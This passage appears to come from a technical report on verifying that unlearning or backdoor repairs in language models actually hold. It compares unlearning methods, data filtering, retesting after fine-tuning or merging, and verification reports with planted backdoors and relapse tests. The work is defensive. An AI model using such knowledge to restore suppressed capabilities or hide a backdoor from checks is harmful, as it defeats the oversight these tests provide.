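| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

MLP Breaking trains some of the model's layers to give outputs unrelated to their old ones. CIR, an earlier technique, removes the dominant directions from the weight updates instead of from the loss. The result in the last row is impressive because the model regained little and lost almost none of its general knowledge. But most of the improvement came from CIR, and adding only MCU to RMU hardly helped. The table also has no reference model, so we can't tell whether the last method removed everything or just most of it.

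The formula also gives some reason for caution, because it implies that retraining for 100 times as many steps would reverse 99% of the change in the minor direction too. Xiao and colleagues argue that this would not happen in practice, since updates along minor directions tend to cancel out between examples. They may be right, but checking this would require a much longer relapse test.

A third group would rather filter unwanted material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training and had no visible effect on unrelated abilities. Filtering also suits a safety case better. Several researchers have argued that a model's resistance to many different tampering attacks is strong evidence that the capability is absent rather than hidden. Filtered models are so far the best candidates for this argument.

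Supporters of filtering acknowledge its limits. In two earlier studies, filtering toxic text from the training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with crimes, which require no special knowledge. Teaching the model false biology as an extra precaution did not help, and often raised its score on the dangerous questions.

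People disagree partly because they mean different things by a safety claim. The sceptics are right that no unlearning method tested so far can guarantee that nobody will restore a capability in published weights. Unlearning can still help support the claim that a monitored model is less likely to help an amateur, provided it fails for different reasons than the other safeguards do. Filtering the training data is a better way to remove knowledge, but only for a model that the developer has yet to train.

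### What to do when the proof falls short

Retraining without the bad data is the most thorough option, but only if the developer has found that data. Retraining an adapter may take minutes. For a large base model, the developer may be able to resume training from a copy saved before the poisoned data was introduced, which takes less compute than starting again. Exact deletion avoids the problem if the training method allows it, but no large language model is yet trained that way.

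Discarding a model or adapter is better than repairing it when an equally good replacement is available, as one usually is for a free adapter. Finding all the copies is the hard part. Under the EU chapter, companies should keep a register of every device that holds unreleased weights, and a company without one can't be sure it has discarded them all.

Restricting access keeps a model useful to people with a good reason to have it. The EU chapter lists narrower licences, withdrawal and recall among the measures for a model whose risks are not acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a hosted model could filter dangerous knowledge out of it and store that knowledge in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for vetted users. If the developer later stopped trusting a user, it could cut off that user's access to the database without changing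 the model.

The last option is to accept that the capability remains and keep the model under safeguards indefinitely. Developers already do this with capabilities they want to keep. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI designated the model Critical and strengthened its safeguards for release instead of trying to remove the skill.

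Safeguards work only while they are maintained, and they stop working as soon as someone steals the weights. A company that relies on them therefore has to protect the weight files for as long as the files exist. It should plan for attackers roughly like those described in the EU chapter, a team comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. Safeguards are a poor choice for a suppressed backdoor with an unknown trigger, because nobody knows what the monitors should look for.

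### When to test again

A verifier should test again when the model, its use or the available tests change, not on a fixed schedule.

Fine-tuning, even on harmless data, is the most obvious reason to test a model again. Quantization is another, and every version that a developer distributes needs its own test. Merging is easy to overlook. People often combine models by averaging their weights, which can undo half of the repair if the other model is a relative that still has the behaviour. For example, if unlearning moved a weight from 3 to 8, averaging it with the original value gives 5.5. Two adapters that each passed can also fail when combined, so the combination should be tested too.

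Even if the weights stay the same, new tools, more time to reason or a new language may bring out something that earlier tests did not. The EU chapter lists new tools and longer reasoning among its reasons for updating a safety report, along with serious incidents, near misses and better evaluation methods. If a company deliberately changes a model, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have stayed the same.

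A retest can be much smaller than the original verification. Running the known triggers and one short relapse test will catch most failures, as long as the verifier first confirms that the same settings still expose the problem in the unrepaired model. If the model fails either test, or the change to it was large, the verifier should repeat the full set of tests. Developers who publish weights can't run these retests for people who later fine-tune the model, but they can at least publish the test prompts, settings and reference models so that those users don't have to start from nothing.

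### What a verification report should contain

Some of this list comes from the EU chapter's rules on safety reports. The items on reference models, relapse tests and controls are proposals based on the experiments in earlier sections.

- **The model.** Identify the exact file with a digital fingerprint, and give its numerical precision, system prompt and tools.
- **The claim.** State the inputs, the amount of retraining and the reference models, and how much those models differ from one another.
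- **The verifier's position.** Say who paid for the work and what access, time and computing the verifier had. The EU chapter considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations.
- **Every test, including the failures.** List the settings that the tester tried and abandoned. A reader who sees only the best or worst of 20 runs can't judge it.
- **Raw answers.** The EU chapter asks for at least five random samples from each evaluation. Five are enough to show what a test looked like but not to check its result, since five clean answers are compatible with a failure rate of 45%.
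- **Relapse curves.** Show the whole curve for the repaired, unrepaired and reference models, with the spread between seeds.
- **Planted controls.** Give their number and kinds, how many survived the repair, and how many each test and each pair of tests missed.
- **The conclusion and its limits.** Give the remaining probability under more than one starting assumption, the changes that would cancel the result, and what the owner will do if the behaviour returns.

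A conclusion might read, with invented numbers: "The repair removed 54 of 60 planted backdoors. In a separate set, the relapse test caught all 30 backdoors that we had suppressed but not removed. If the original backdoor resembles these, the chance that it survives is about 1%, and probably below 3%. We have no estimate for other kinds of backdoor. This result no longer holds if anyone fine-tunes, merges or quantizes the model."

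The public version should leave out a working trigger while people are still using unrepaired copies. Those users first need a warning and a replacement or repaired file. Outside reviewers should get the trigger in confidence, because they can't repeat the most important tests without it.
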